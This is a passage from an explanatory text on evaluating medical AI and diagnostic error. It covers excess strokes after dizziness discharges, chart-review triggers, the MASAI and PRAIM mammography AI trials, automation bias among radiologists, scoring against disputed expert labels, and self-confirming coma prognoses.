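The analyst then checks the link both backward and forward in time. Among about 190,000 patients admitted with a stroke, emergency visits for dizziness were unusually common in the two weeks before admission, while visits for back or abdominal pain were not. Among about 30,000 patients sent home with a diagnosis of harmless dizziness, stroke admissions were unusually common in the first weeks, while heart attacks stayed at a low, steady rate. If frailty alone explained the strokes, heart attacks should have risen too.

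Some people who really have an inner-ear problem will have an unrelated stroke within a month. To remove these coincidences, Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Dizzy Stroke ED Specs* subtracts the stroke rate in the same patients from day 91 to day 360, when the danger from an untreated small stroke has mostly passed. That period lasts 270 days, so a ninth of its strokes gives the number expected in 30 days.

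Suppose a group of hospitals sends 20,000 patients home with a dizziness diagnosis. In the first 30 days, 60 of them enter hospital with a stroke, and between days 91 and 360 another 90 do. The expected number for 30 days is 90 ÷ 9 = 10. The excess is 60 − 10 = 50 strokes, or 25 per 10,000 discharges, and the method attributes these to missed diagnoses. (The published formula also makes small adjustments that hardly matter at this size.)

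About 50 of the 60 cases probably began with a missed stroke, but nobody has judged any of the cases, and the calculation can't show which ones they were. A manager therefore couldn't use it to decide whether a particular doctor made a mistake.

The excess measures harm, which is much rarer than error. Fewer than 20 percent of people with a small stroke or a brief blockage have a major stroke within 90 days, so Liberman and Newman-Toker estimate at least five missed diagnoses for every one that leads to a stroke admission. At that rate, the 50 excess strokes would imply at least 250 missed diagnoses. But prompt treatment would not have prevented all 50 strokes. The method also does not count false positives, such as healthy people a cautious doctor keeps in hospital overnight.

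Analyzing return visits works best for diseases that get worse quickly if a doctor misses them. Undiagnosed diabetes causes damage over years, so the data would show no early peak in return visits.

### How much data the method needs

The National Quality Forum's *Measure Worksheet 3614* gives results for 967 American emergency departments from 2015 to 2017. The average excess was 17.7 strokes per 10,000 discharges, but individual departments ranged from −29 to 165, and more than a quarter had negative scores. A missed diagnosis can't prevent strokes, so the negative scores are presumably due to chance. The average department had only about 400 eligible patients over the three years, so a single stroke changes its score by about 25 per 10,000.

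Liberman and Newman-Toker recommend at least 50 to 100 outcome events, which can require 5,000 to 50,000 visits. One hospital might need five years to collect them, while a regional network could do it in six months.

The forum, which evaluated healthcare quality measures, did not endorse this one at that stage, and its *Comments Received Spring 2021 Cycle* lists the committee's recommendation as negative. Some reviewers doubted that emergency doctors could reliably find these strokes without advanced scans. Others questioned the assumption that strokes after day 90 are unrelated to the original diagnosis. If some are related, the expected rate is too high and the method underestimates the harm.

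### Electronic triggers and chart review

Someone has to read the records to learn from individual mistakes. Electronic triggers are rules that narrow the search by picking out visits followed by a warning sign, such as an unplanned return within days. Clinicians can then check whether anyone missed something.

Most flagged visits contain no error. Marks, Gibney and colleagues (2026), in *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED Using eTriggers*, tested two triggers at nine hospitals in one American network. Two physicians read each chart to see whether the emergency team had missed a chance to make a correct or timely diagnosis. They found missed opportunities in 11 percent of patients who were sent home and then admitted within 72 hours, and in 18.6 percent of ward patients who needed intensive care within 24 hours. Among children, Mahajan, Singh and colleagues found missed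 opportunities in only 2.6 percent of 2,937 flagged records (*Epidemiology of diagnostic errors in pediatric emergency departments using electronic triggers*).

These percentages apply only to the flagged charts, and a patient whose missed disease never caused a return visit was never flagged. To estimate the error rate for the whole department, a hospital would also have to read a random sample of the unflagged charts, as with the insurance denials that nobody appealed.

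Chart review also depends on opinion. The physicians in Marks's study agreed on 82 percent of the charts before they discussed their differences. They could also see what happened to the patients later, which can make a diagnosis seem more obvious than it was. Liberman and Newman-Toker add that charts tend to lack the findings that would expose an error, because doctors can't record the results of checks they never made, such as an examination of the patient's eye movements.

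Marks and colleagues then gave the same task to six language models. Claude Sonnet 4 caught 18 of the 21 missed diagnoses among the 72-hour returns, but it also flagged 75 of the 170 charts with no missed diagnosis. GPT-5 mini caught nine and wrongly flagged 29. On the intensive-care charts, GPT-5 mini caught only one of 18.

GPT-5 mini nevertheless agreed with the physicians most, and Claude Sonnet 4 agreed least. Across both groups of charts, the physicians found no error in 86 percent of cases, so a reviewer who never found an error would have matched their final verdict that often. A hospital that chose its screening model by agreement with its doctors could easily pick one that misses most errors.

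With the best model for each trigger, physicians could have skipped about half the charts and still found at least 80 percent of the errors, cutting their reading time from 24 hours to about 12. The researchers chose the cut-off scores on the same charts they used to measure the saving, so the saving would probably be smaller on new charts. They last ran the models in March 2026, and newer models may do better.

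In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to reduce diagnostic errors in emergency medicine*, Taylor, Sangal and colleagues (2025) propose adding a step that drops return visits with no plausible link between the first symptom and the later disease. Reviewers would then not spend time on a man who comes in with a sprained wrist and returns with pneumonia.

### Before and after an AI tool

A hospital group could use the excess-event method to check an AI tool that suggests diagnoses to emergency doctors. The method counts what happens to patients after doctors decide, so the results would reflect both the tool's accuracy and its influence on doctors.

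| | Before the tool | After the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Dizziness discharges | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Strokes in days 1–30 | 60 | 80 |
| Strokes in days 91–360 | 90 | 90 |
| Expected strokes in 30 days | 10 | 10 |
| Excess strokes | 50 | 70 |
| Excess per 10,000 discharges | 25 | 35 |

The excess has risen by 40 percent, but chance could explain the rise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change runs from about 3 fewer strokes to 43 more. By the rule of thumb used for the bail trial, the group would need about 56,000 discharges in each period to detect a rise of this size reliably. It would also have to wait almost a year after the last visit to count the late strokes. Waiting for interval cancers, which appear between breast screenings, takes even longer.

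Even a statistically clear change might have nothing to do with missed diagnoses. If patients are older, strokes will rise in both the early and the late period, and the subtraction will remove most of the difference. But the subtraction won't help if the tool changes which patients doctors send home. Suppose doctors begin to admit 4,000 patients with harmless dizziness they would previously have discharged. The same 50 excess strokes now follow 16,000 discharges instead of 20,000, so the rate rises from 25 to 31 per 10,000 even though doctors missed no more strokes than before. Dividing by everyone who arrived with dizziness avoids this problem.

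Changes in coding can hide harm. If the AI also drafts the notes and more often records "nausea" where doctors used to write "dizziness", some missed strokes will drop out of the count. Staff could also choose codes deliberately to improve the figures, a risk that Liberman and Newman-Toker mention. Selecting patients by the complaint a nurse recorded on arrival is safer, provided the tool doesn't contribute to that record.

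Patients may also return to a different hospital, as 37 percent of the misdiagnosed patients did in one large study of missed brain haemorrhages. Liberman and Newman-Toker argue that a hospital can still follow its own trend without data from elsewhere, but this works only if the share of patients who go elsewhere stays the same. Suppose a hospital sees 75 percent of the strokes among its former patients until a competitor opens a stroke unit, and then sees 60 percent. An excess of 50 strokes would appear as about 38 before the unit opened and 30 after, an apparent improvement of 20 percent. Insurance claims or regional records that cover all hospitals would prevent this mistake.

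Finally, the rate may have been changing regardless of the tool. In the National Quality Forum's data, the average excess fell from 26.6 per 10,000 in 2009–2011 to 20.1 in 2012–2014 and 17.7 in 2015–2017. A hospital that introduced an ineffective tool in 2012 could easily have credited it with the decline. The set of hospitals also changed between periods, which may account for part of the trend.

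Comparing hospitals with and without the tool over the same months would remove any trend they share. A group with many emergency departments could randomly choose which ones get the tool first. If the excess rose more in the departments that got it first, reviewers could check the charts of patients who returned with a stroke to see whether the tool had suggested a harmless diagnosis before the doctor sent them home.

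## AI in breast cancer screening: waiting for the outcome

Breast screening programmes in Europe usually have two radiologists read every mammogram, which is called double reading. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (2023), cite an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than a single reading. Difficult cases and disagreements go to arbitration, often a "consensus meeting" where radiologists review the images and decide together whether to recall the woman for more tests. In Germany the two radiologists read independently, and a head radiologist joins the discussion if either of them finds something suspicious. In Skåne, in southern Sweden, the second reader can see the first reader's conclusion.

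A recalled woman has further scans and, if they look suspicious, a biopsy, so the programme usually knows within weeks whether she has cancer. A woman with a clear mammogram normally has no further tests until her next invitation, 18 months to three years later. This is another case of selective labels. The main evidence of a mistake is an interval cancer, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds, usually because it has caused symptoms. Interval cancers make up around 30 percent of all cancers in screened women, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* (2024).

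An interval cancer doesn't prove that the radiologists made an error, because some tumours grow quickly after the mammogram and others don't show up on it. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) reports that when radiologists re-examined the mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers, they found visible signs of cancer in 31 percent. In a review of 46 cases, *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (2026), radiologists classed 17 percent as missed and 41 percent as invisible even in hindsight. The rest had faint or ambiguous signs.

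A programme that randomly assigns women to two methods of reading doesn't need to sort its interval cancers this way. Tumours that nobody could have seen will be about equally common in both groups, so, unlike with strokes after dizziness, there is no need to subtract expected events. But these tumours limit how far the interval cancer rate can fall. If better reading could have caught 30 percent of interval cancers, a tool that caught half of those would lower the rate by only 15 percent.

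### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) enrolled about 106,000 women in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. A computer randomly assigned each mammogram to standard double reading or to reading with Transpara, an AI system from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. Transpara gave each mammogram in the AI group a cancer risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those with a score of 10, and one read the rest. The radiologists could see the score from the start, and for scores of 8 and above they could then turn on marks that highlighted suspicious areas. They were instructed to recall women in the top 1 percent of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

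Most women in the AI group had only one reader, so the researchers worried about missed cancers and set a safety limit they could check early. They could stop the trial if the AI group's detection rate fell from the usual 5 cancers per 1,000 women to 3. They also watched for a fall in the overall recall rate, which could have meant readers were overlooking cancers. A first count of cancers was ready in September 2022, less than two months after enrolment reached 80,000.

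Lång and colleagues published these early results in 2023. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported cancer detection for all the women. In January 2026, more than three years after the last mammogram, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues) added the interval cancers.

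| Published | Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (first 80,000 women) | Readings by radiologists | 46,345 | 83,231 |
| | Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| 2025 (all women) | Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| | Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| | False alarms, per 1,000 | 14.6 | 14.5 |
| 2026 (all women) | Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
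| | Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

By 2025 it was clear that radiologists using the AI did 44 percent less reading and found 29 percent more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference of 12 percent that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41).

### What a non-inferiority trial can establish

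MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. This design suits a method that has some other advantage, in this case a lighter workload. The researchers set the margin at 20 percent more interval cancers.

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial met its goal because the upper limit is below 1.20. But the confidence interval ranges from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more, so the trial does not establish that the AI prevents any. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), based on the journal's announcement, nevertheless presents the 12 percent reduction as an effect of the AI.

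The trial only just met its goal. With 84 interval cancers in the AI group instead of 82, the upper limit would have been about 1.21. With 93 in each group, the limit would have been about 1.33, and the trial would have failed the test without any sign that the AI did harm. A trial can fail a non-inferiority test just because it is too small.

Choosing the margin is also a value judgement. At the control group's rate, 20 percent more interval cancers would mean about 35 extra cases per 100,000 women. A programme that can't find enough radiologists might accept that risk to avoid long delays, while a well-staffed one might not.

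By the rule of thumb used for the bail trial, a trial would need about 600,000 women in each group to reliably detect a true reduction of 12 percent. England is now starting a larger trial, EDITH, which will invite nearly 700,000 women (The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026)). England screens women every three years, so more interval cancers will appear per woman than in Sweden, but the researchers will also have to wait longer for them.

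### Overdiagnosis

Some breast cancers would never have caused symptoms in the woman's lifetime. Finding a cancer like this is called overdiagnosis, and it can lead to surgery or radiotherapy that she didn't need, so finding more cancers isn't necessarily an improvement. A biopsy can't rule out overdiagnosis, because it shows that the cells are cancerous but not whether they would ever have caused symptoms.

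Random assignment should have given the two MASAI groups about the same number of women with cancer. But by the end of follow-up, doctors had diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other group. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance may explain part of the difference of 65. The rest must be either slow-growing cancers that would have been found in a later screening round or overdiagnosed cancers.

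This also affects the comparison of 80.5 with 73.8 percent, because the share of cancers found at screening can rise even if the AI prevents no interval cancers. With the same 93 interval cancers as the control group, the AI group's share would still have been 78 percent (338 of 431).

Tumour type is some evidence of which explanation is right. In situ cancers, which have not spread beyond the ducts or lobules where they began, are more likely to be harmless than invasive ones, especially if they are low-grade. Of the 76 additional cancers in MASAI, 53 were invasive and 23 in situ. The AI group had more cancers of the faster-growing subtypes than the control group, but no more low-grade cancers of the ducts. An expert panel therefore concluded in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026) that the additional cancers suggest a real benefit rather than overdiagnosis.

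The evidence for earlier detection is mixed. Of the 53 additional invasive cancers, 33 were grade I, the least aggressive grade, and the numbers of cancers larger than 20 mm were similar (44 with AI and 48 without). Among the interval cancers, the AI group had fewer large tumours (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59). Earlier detection would produce these differences in interval cancers, but Gommers and colleagues report them only descriptively.

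Later screening rounds will be more informative. If the AI found slow-growing cancers early, the next rounds should find fewer in the AI group, and the totals for the two groups should converge. If the additional cancers were overdiagnosed, the gap of 65 should remain. But if the programme starts using AI for everyone, the AI will find harmless cancers in the control group too, and the gap could close even if the additional cancers were overdiagnosed.

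Earlier technologies give reason for caution. Lång and colleagues cite a study of older detection software, without modern AI, in which detection of in situ cancers rose by 34 percent with no parallel rise in invasive ones. Tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, finds more cancers than ordinary mammograms, but research has not convincingly shown that it reduces interval cancers.

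### PRAIM: when radiologists choose whether to use the AI

The German study PRAIM was more than four times as large as MASAI, with 461,818 women, but it did not assign them at random. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes how radiologists at 12 sites chose, for each mammogram, whether to open it in a viewer with AI support. The software, from the company Vara, tagged more than half of all mammograms as normal. It also had a "safety net" that alerted radiologists when they were about to clear a mammogram the AI had rated highly suspicious.

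Some radiologists used the AI viewer for mammograms tagged as normal, then switched to their old software for the others. They did this for practical reasons, such as a zoom function that the AI viewer at first lacked. As a result, the women in the group without AI were more likely to have cancer to begin with. Radiologists also differed in how often they used the AI and how readily they recalled women.

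To correct for this, Eisemann and colleagues estimated how likely each mammogram was to be read with AI, based on who the readers were and whether the software had tagged it as normal. They gave the most weight to mammograms that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
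| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 | +18% |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% |

The adjustment more than doubled the estimated gain in detection and turned a rise in recalls into a slight fall. The results therefore depend heavily on the statistical model, whereas MASAI's come from a direct comparison of the two groups. The model assumes that when the same radiologists read mammograms with the same tag, their choice of viewer was unrelated to whether the woman had cancer. That would be false if, for example, they switched viewers whenever an image looked worrying. Eisemann and colleagues tested for remaining bias with a placebo comparison, in which the AI should have had no effect. The estimated difference was close to zero, but the confidence interval ran from −10 to +12 percent, so a moderate bias is still possible.

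The adjustment was possible only because the software had scored every mammogram, including those that radiologists read without seeing the result. A deployer that can't randomise should at least record the AI's output for cases that people decide without seeing it.

PRAIM covers a wider range of conditions than MASAI. In PRAIM, 119 radiologists read mammograms from five manufacturers' machines, while 16 radiologists at a single centre read all of MASAI's mammograms. But both PRAIM groups had double reading, so the study can't show directly whether one radiologist with AI can safely replace two.

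Overdiagnosis is a bigger concern in PRAIM than in MASAI. The additional cancers in PRAIM, one per 1,000 women, were about 60 percent in situ and 40 percent invasive, and the rise in invasive cancers was not statistically significant. In MASAI, 70 percent of the additional cancers were invasive. Eisemann and colleagues planned to examine interval cancers in PRAIM after two to three years of follow-up.

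### Radiologists shown wrong suggestions

Radiologists can catch an AI's mistakes only if they keep examining the images themselves. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious mammograms looked on a standard scale, using suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

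| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

These falls overstate the harm. Nobody rated the mammograms without a suggestion, and the correct suggestions probably helped the radiologists reach 80 percent. A wrong rating also doesn't always change the decision to recall.

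*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) did include a baseline. Ten readers from England's screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. For the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 percent without the AI to 39 percent with it, or from about ten cancers to five or six. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these images slightly less intently with the AI.

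False alarms from the AI did not have the same effect. On 14 healthy women's mammograms that the AI had marked, the readers correctly cleared 39 percent with its help and 21 percent without it. This may be because the software displayed a score beside each mark, and a low score reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the researchers advised vendors to concentrate on reducing missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false alarms.

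The researchers deliberately included many cancers that the AI had missed, 14 of the 40 in this test. In ordinary use, the harm from its misses has to be weighed against the cancers it helps readers find. In another experiment led by Gommers, 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms and were more accurate overall with AI support than without it, according to the radiologists' society RSNA.

In MASAI, reliance on low scores would be the most worrying kind. Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists found only six cancers in 30,464 mammograms scored 1 to 7, or about one in 5,000. Only one radiologist read each of these mammograms, knowing that the AI considered it low-risk. The researchers intended the scores to influence readers, expecting fewer false alarms at low scores and fewer missed cancers at high ones. The interval cancer result suggests that this influence did not cause a large net increase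 in missed cancers, but a subgroup could be harmed even if the overall rate did not rise. For example, screening found 31 lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, in the AI group and 40 in the control group, though this difference may be due to chance.

Radiologists' reliance on the AI may also change over time. The gain in detection grew from 20 percent in MASAI's first report to 29 percent in the second, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to use the AI better and come to trust it more. Lång and colleagues warn that evidence of safety could make radiologists rely on the AI too much.

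### Signals during the wait

A screening programme can monitor its recall rate every week. A sharp fall may mean that readers are missing cancers, and a sharp rise that they are recalling more healthy women. But the rate can stay the same while readers recall the wrong women. Suppose a programme recalls 20 women per 1,000 and finds cancer in five of them. If readers then miss one of those cancers and recall one more healthy woman instead, the recall rate is still 20 per 1,000. The share of recalled women who have cancer falls from 25 to 20 percent, so tracking that share as well is useful. But overdiagnosis would also raise this share, so an increase is not necessarily an improvement.

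The arbitration rate shows how often cases are difficult or readers disagree. In MASAI it was 3.8 percent with AI and 3.7 percent without, which eased the worry that radiologists reading alone would refer many more cases. But the rate is a weak signal of missed cancers. A single reader has no colleague to disagree with, and two readers who have both seen the same low AI score may agree because of it.

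When a radiologist and the AI disagree about a case, it may deserve another look. In PRAIM, radiologists accepted 1,077 of the safety net's 2,233 alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected the other 1,156, and Eisemann and colleagues could not yet tell how many of those rejections were mistakes. Some programmes automatically send cases to arbitration when the AI disagrees with the readers, even if both radiologists have cleared them.

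Most of these disagreements will be false alarms because cancer is rare. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) draws on 129,385 Norwegian mammograms, of which 947 were followed by a cancer diagnosis at screening or before the next round. The top 5 percent of AI scores would be about 6,500 mammograms, so at least 85 percent of the women with those scores had no such diagnosis.

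Many missed cancers produce no disagreement between the AI and the radiologists. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* (2023), an AI gave its top score to 93 percent of the cancers that radiologists found at screening, but to only 40 percent of interval cancers. A programme that reviewed every cleared mammogram with a top score would not have looked again at the other 60 percent.

The distribution of the AI's scores is available from the first day. Transpara's developers had set it to give about 10 percent of mammograms a score of 10, but in MASAI only 7.2 percent received that score. Researchers who ran Google's mammography AI at 12 English sites had to reset its threshold because of a similar shift, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026). Such a shift shows that the mammograms or the women differ from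 those the developers used, but it doesn't show whether the AI is missing more cancers.

An update can also make the evidence out of date before it arrives. MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) found that version 2.1 of an AI model gave its top score to 93.5 percent of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1 percent with version 1.7. For interval cancers, the figure stayed at about 45 percent. A programme that tested the update only on cancers its radiologists had found would have seen an improvement that did not extend to the ones they had missed. Lång and colleagues plan to store MASAI's mammograms so that researchers can run new versions on them, but this won't show how radiologists would respond to the new scores.

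A more sensitive test can shorten the wait for some women. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes a trial in women with clear mammograms but a high AI risk score. The rate of "early detection failure" among those who had an MRI scan was less than a fifth of the rate among the others. A programme could also scan a random sample of all cleared women to look for cancers that both the radiologists and the AI missed. But at MASAI's rates, only one or two in every 1,000 women scanned would go on to have an interval cancer, and MRI may increase overdiagnosis.

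## Skin disease and coma: when specialists' opinions are the only standard

A missed breast cancer that matters usually comes to light, but for some decisions no later event would reveal a mistake, so specialists' opinions are the only standard. This is often true when dermatologists diagnose skin conditions from photographs. It is also true when intensive care doctors predict that a comatose patient will not wake and then withdraw life support, because nobody can find out whether the patient would have woken. A developer can ask several specialists about each case, but they often disagree, and when they agree they may all be making the same mistake.

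### From one label to a range

A dermatologist who sees only a photograph often gives a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of possible conditions. Developers usually merge several such lists into one "correct" label and score the AI against it. One common rule gives a condition a full point for each first place, half a point for each second place and a third of a point for each third place. The condition with the most points becomes the label.

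Suppose five dermatologists look at a photograph of a small dark red spot. It could be a haemangioma (a harmless growth of blood vessels) or a melanoma (a dangerous cancer).

| Dermatologist | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Haemangioma | Melanoma |
| 2 | Haemangioma | Melanoma |
| 3 | Melanoma | none |
| 4 | Melanoma | Haemangioma |
| 5 | Haemangioma | Mole |

Haemangioma gets 3.5 points, melanoma 3 and mole 0.5, so haemangioma becomes the label. An AI that answers "melanoma" is marked wrong, although four of the five specialists listed melanoma.

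Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, instead keep the whole distribution, which here is 50 percent haemangioma, 43 percent melanoma and 7 percent mole. They also treat these percentages as uncertain, because five other dermatologists would have written different lists. To measure that uncertainty, they generate many alternative sets of percentages that fit the lists and count how often each condition ranks first.

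How much the draws vary depends on how much the analyst trusts the panel. In one of Stutz and colleagues' two statistical models, the draws come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertain shares. Its parameters are the percentages above multiplied by a number representing that trust. With a value of 7, the five lists count as about seven votes, and with a value of 70, as about 70. Nobody knows the right value, so Stutz and colleagues repeat the evaluation with several.

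Suppose an AI diagnoses 100 cases. The dermatologists agree on 70 of them, and the AI gives their answer in 63 of those. The other 30 are as disputed as the red spot. In these, the AI names the leading condition in 20 and the runner-up in 10.

| Trust in the panel | Leading condition comes top | Runner-up comes top | AI's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (7 votes) | 58% | 41% | 79% |
| Higher (70 votes) | 73% | 27% | 80% |
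| Complete | 100% | 0% | 83% |

At low trust, the AI's expected number of correct answers is 63 + 20 × 0.58 + 10 × 0.41, or about 79. This is an average over the draws, most of which give between 73 and 84 percent. The usual method gives 83 percent with no range.

Stutz and colleagues applied this to photographs in which an AI had to choose among 419 skin conditions. In at least a quarter of cases, the leading condition was seriously in doubt. At a medium level of trust, accuracy varied by up to 4 percentage points between the best and worst draws, and scoring against a single label typically overestimated accuracy. A deployer choosing between two tools should compare them on the same draws, since a draw that lowers one tool's score may also lower the other's.

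One of their cases resembles the red spot. Six dermatologists gave lists that, taken together, ranked haemangioma and melanoma almost equally. One AI model's three suggestions included haemangioma but not melanoma, while another's included both. If haemangioma were the only correct label, both models would count as right. The first AI model's suggestions contained the leading condition in 70 percent of the draws under one statistical model and 52 percent under the other. For the second AI model, the figures were 100 and 99 percent.

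Scores fell much further and the ranking of the four AI models changed when Stutz and colleagues required a model's top two or three suggestions to match the panel's. Grouping the 419 conditions into low, medium and high risk removed only part of the uncertainty. Many cases still had some support for more than one risk level, so a developer's claim about "accuracy on high-risk cases" depends on whose opinion decides which cases are high-risk.

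Specialists can disagree because some are careless or inexperienced, or because the photograph doesn't show enough to make a diagnosis. Two dermatologists informally reviewed the most disputed cases with the researchers and attributed most of the disagreement to missing information. This suggests that asking more specialists would often give a more precise count of opinions without settling the diagnosis, which would require examining the patient or taking a biopsy.

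### The discrepancy ratio

Another approach doesn't need a correct label. *Discrepancy Ratio*, by Daks, Lovchinsky and colleagues, compares how much an AI disagrees with experts to how much the experts disagree with each other. In its simplest version, the ratio is the first amount divided by the second. If two dermatologists disagree in 30 percent of cases on average, and the AI disagrees with a dermatologist in 24 percent, the ratio is 0.8. A ratio below 1 means the AI is closer to the experts than they are to each other.

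*Learn2Agree* (2021) uses a version based on agreement, so in that version a figure above 1 favours the AI. It measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, such as when judges and juries often agree because both convict most defendants.

Daks and colleagues report that their models beat the best human experts on two medical imaging tasks. Their measure ranks experts and models by how closely they agree with the other experts, so an AI can come out best by always giving the most popular answer. Suppose 60 percent of dermatologists would call a type of spot harmless and 40 percent would call it suspicious. Two dermatologists chosen at random disagree 48 percent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). An AI that always says "harmless" disagrees with a random dermatologist 40 percent of the time, or 0.83 times as often. If the minority is right about these spots,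 the AI is wrong every time but still scores better than a typical specialist.

### Why experts score badly on disputed cases

Elangovan and colleagues note that the "correct" answer in such tests is usually a majority vote. If 60 percent of experts choose the majority answer in each case, another expert with the same training should match it about 60 percent of the time. That expert has about a one in 60,000 chance of matching it in at least 80 of 100 cases. If 90 percent of experts choose the majority answer, the expert is almost certain to match it in at least 80 cases.

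A person who guesses at random between two answers scores about 50 percent whether experts mostly agree or are nearly split. An expert therefore beats a guesser by 40 points in the first case but by only 10 in the second. For the same reason, a test full of disputed cases can make a weak AI look as good as a doctor.

To check this, Elangovan and colleagues used 500 chest x-rays on which five radiologists had voted. They compared the majority vote with the answers of three other radiologists and several AI models. These are the results for one of the questions, whether the x-ray shows a support device such as a tube or a pacemaker.

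| Radiologists who gave the majority answer | X-rays | Other radiologists' accuracy | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 50 | 67% | 62% | 60% |
| 4 of 5 | 105 | 90% | 77% | 76% |
| 5 of 5 | 345 | 98% | 72% | 72% |

The models trailed the radiologists by 5 to 7 points on the most disputed x-rays and by 26 points on the undisputed ones. Ranking the models on the disputed cases could also put them in the wrong order. Gemini 2.5 appeared to be better than Gemini 3 where the vote was three to two, but worse where it was unanimous.

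Some gaps in the data are less well supported. For an enlarged heart, Gemini 3 was only 2 points behind the radiologists overall on F1, a score that combines the share of true findings caught with the share of reported findings that are correct. It was 35 points behind on the unanimous x-rays, but only about six of those 162 x-rays showed an enlarged heart. For cloudy areas in the lung, the models were 7 points less accurate than the radiologists even on the unanimous x-rays, so separating the cases by agreement doesn't always reveal a large weakness.

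An AI can exceed the 60 percent limit, which applies to an expert who votes like the others. On spots that 60 percent of dermatologists would call harmless, an AI that always says "harmless" would match the majority of a five-person panel 68 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for a single dermatologist. An AI that outscores doctors on disputed cases may have learned only which opinion is more common.

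The choice of test cases can also change the level of disagreement. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) uses a leave-one-out design, which grades each dermatologist against a consensus that excludes their own opinion. All three dermatologists had considered 318 cases clear enough to judge, but the format of the public data left only 78 usable. The dermatologists had been less confident about those 78 than about the 240 excluded cases, and their consensus was weaker. If Elangovan and colleagues are right, both people and models would probably score higher on the full set.

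### Reporting agreed and disputed cases separately

A deployer should therefore report results separately for cases where specialists agree and cases where they disagree. Elangovan and colleagues recommend giving the number of cases in each group, the number of opinions per case and the share of cases with the disease. Including the score of a specialist who was not on the panel also helps, because without it nobody can tell whether 65 percent is poor.

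Each case needs several opinions, and three are barely enough. If specialists are split 60 to 40 on a case, three chosen at random will all agree 28 percent of the time, while five will all agree only 9 percent of the time. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* finds that about 1,000 opinions in total can give highly reproducible results if the tester chooses the right balance between cases and opinions per case. That is enough for five opinions on each of 200 cases. With the wrong balance, even a larger total can lead to unreliable conclusions.

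In the agreed group, a large gap between the AI and an outside specialist is a good reason to suspect the AI. Success in this group doesn't guarantee success on other cases, since specialists tend to agree on easy ones. In the disputed group, a right-or-wrong score is a poor measure of the AI's quality, and it is more useful to check the effects of its advice. A deployer can count how often the AI leaves out a dangerous condition that at least one specialist listed, and check whether doctors order fewer biopsies after seeing a confident AI diagnosis of haemangioma. Like the judges in the jury study, the specialists on the panel must give their opinions before they see the other answer.

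### Forecasts that confirm themselves

More than 150,000 Americans a year enter hospital after doctors or paramedics restart their hearts. Many are in a coma, and waking can take several days. If doctors think a patient has no chance of waking, the family usually agrees to withdraw life support, and the patient dies.

Suppose doctors judge 100 comatose patients to be hopeless, but ten of them would have woken with further treatment. If the doctors withdraw life support from all 100, every patient dies, and the doctors' forecast looks correct in every record. An AI trained on those records will learn to make the same forecast. If doctors then act on the AI's advice, its accuracy will also look perfect.

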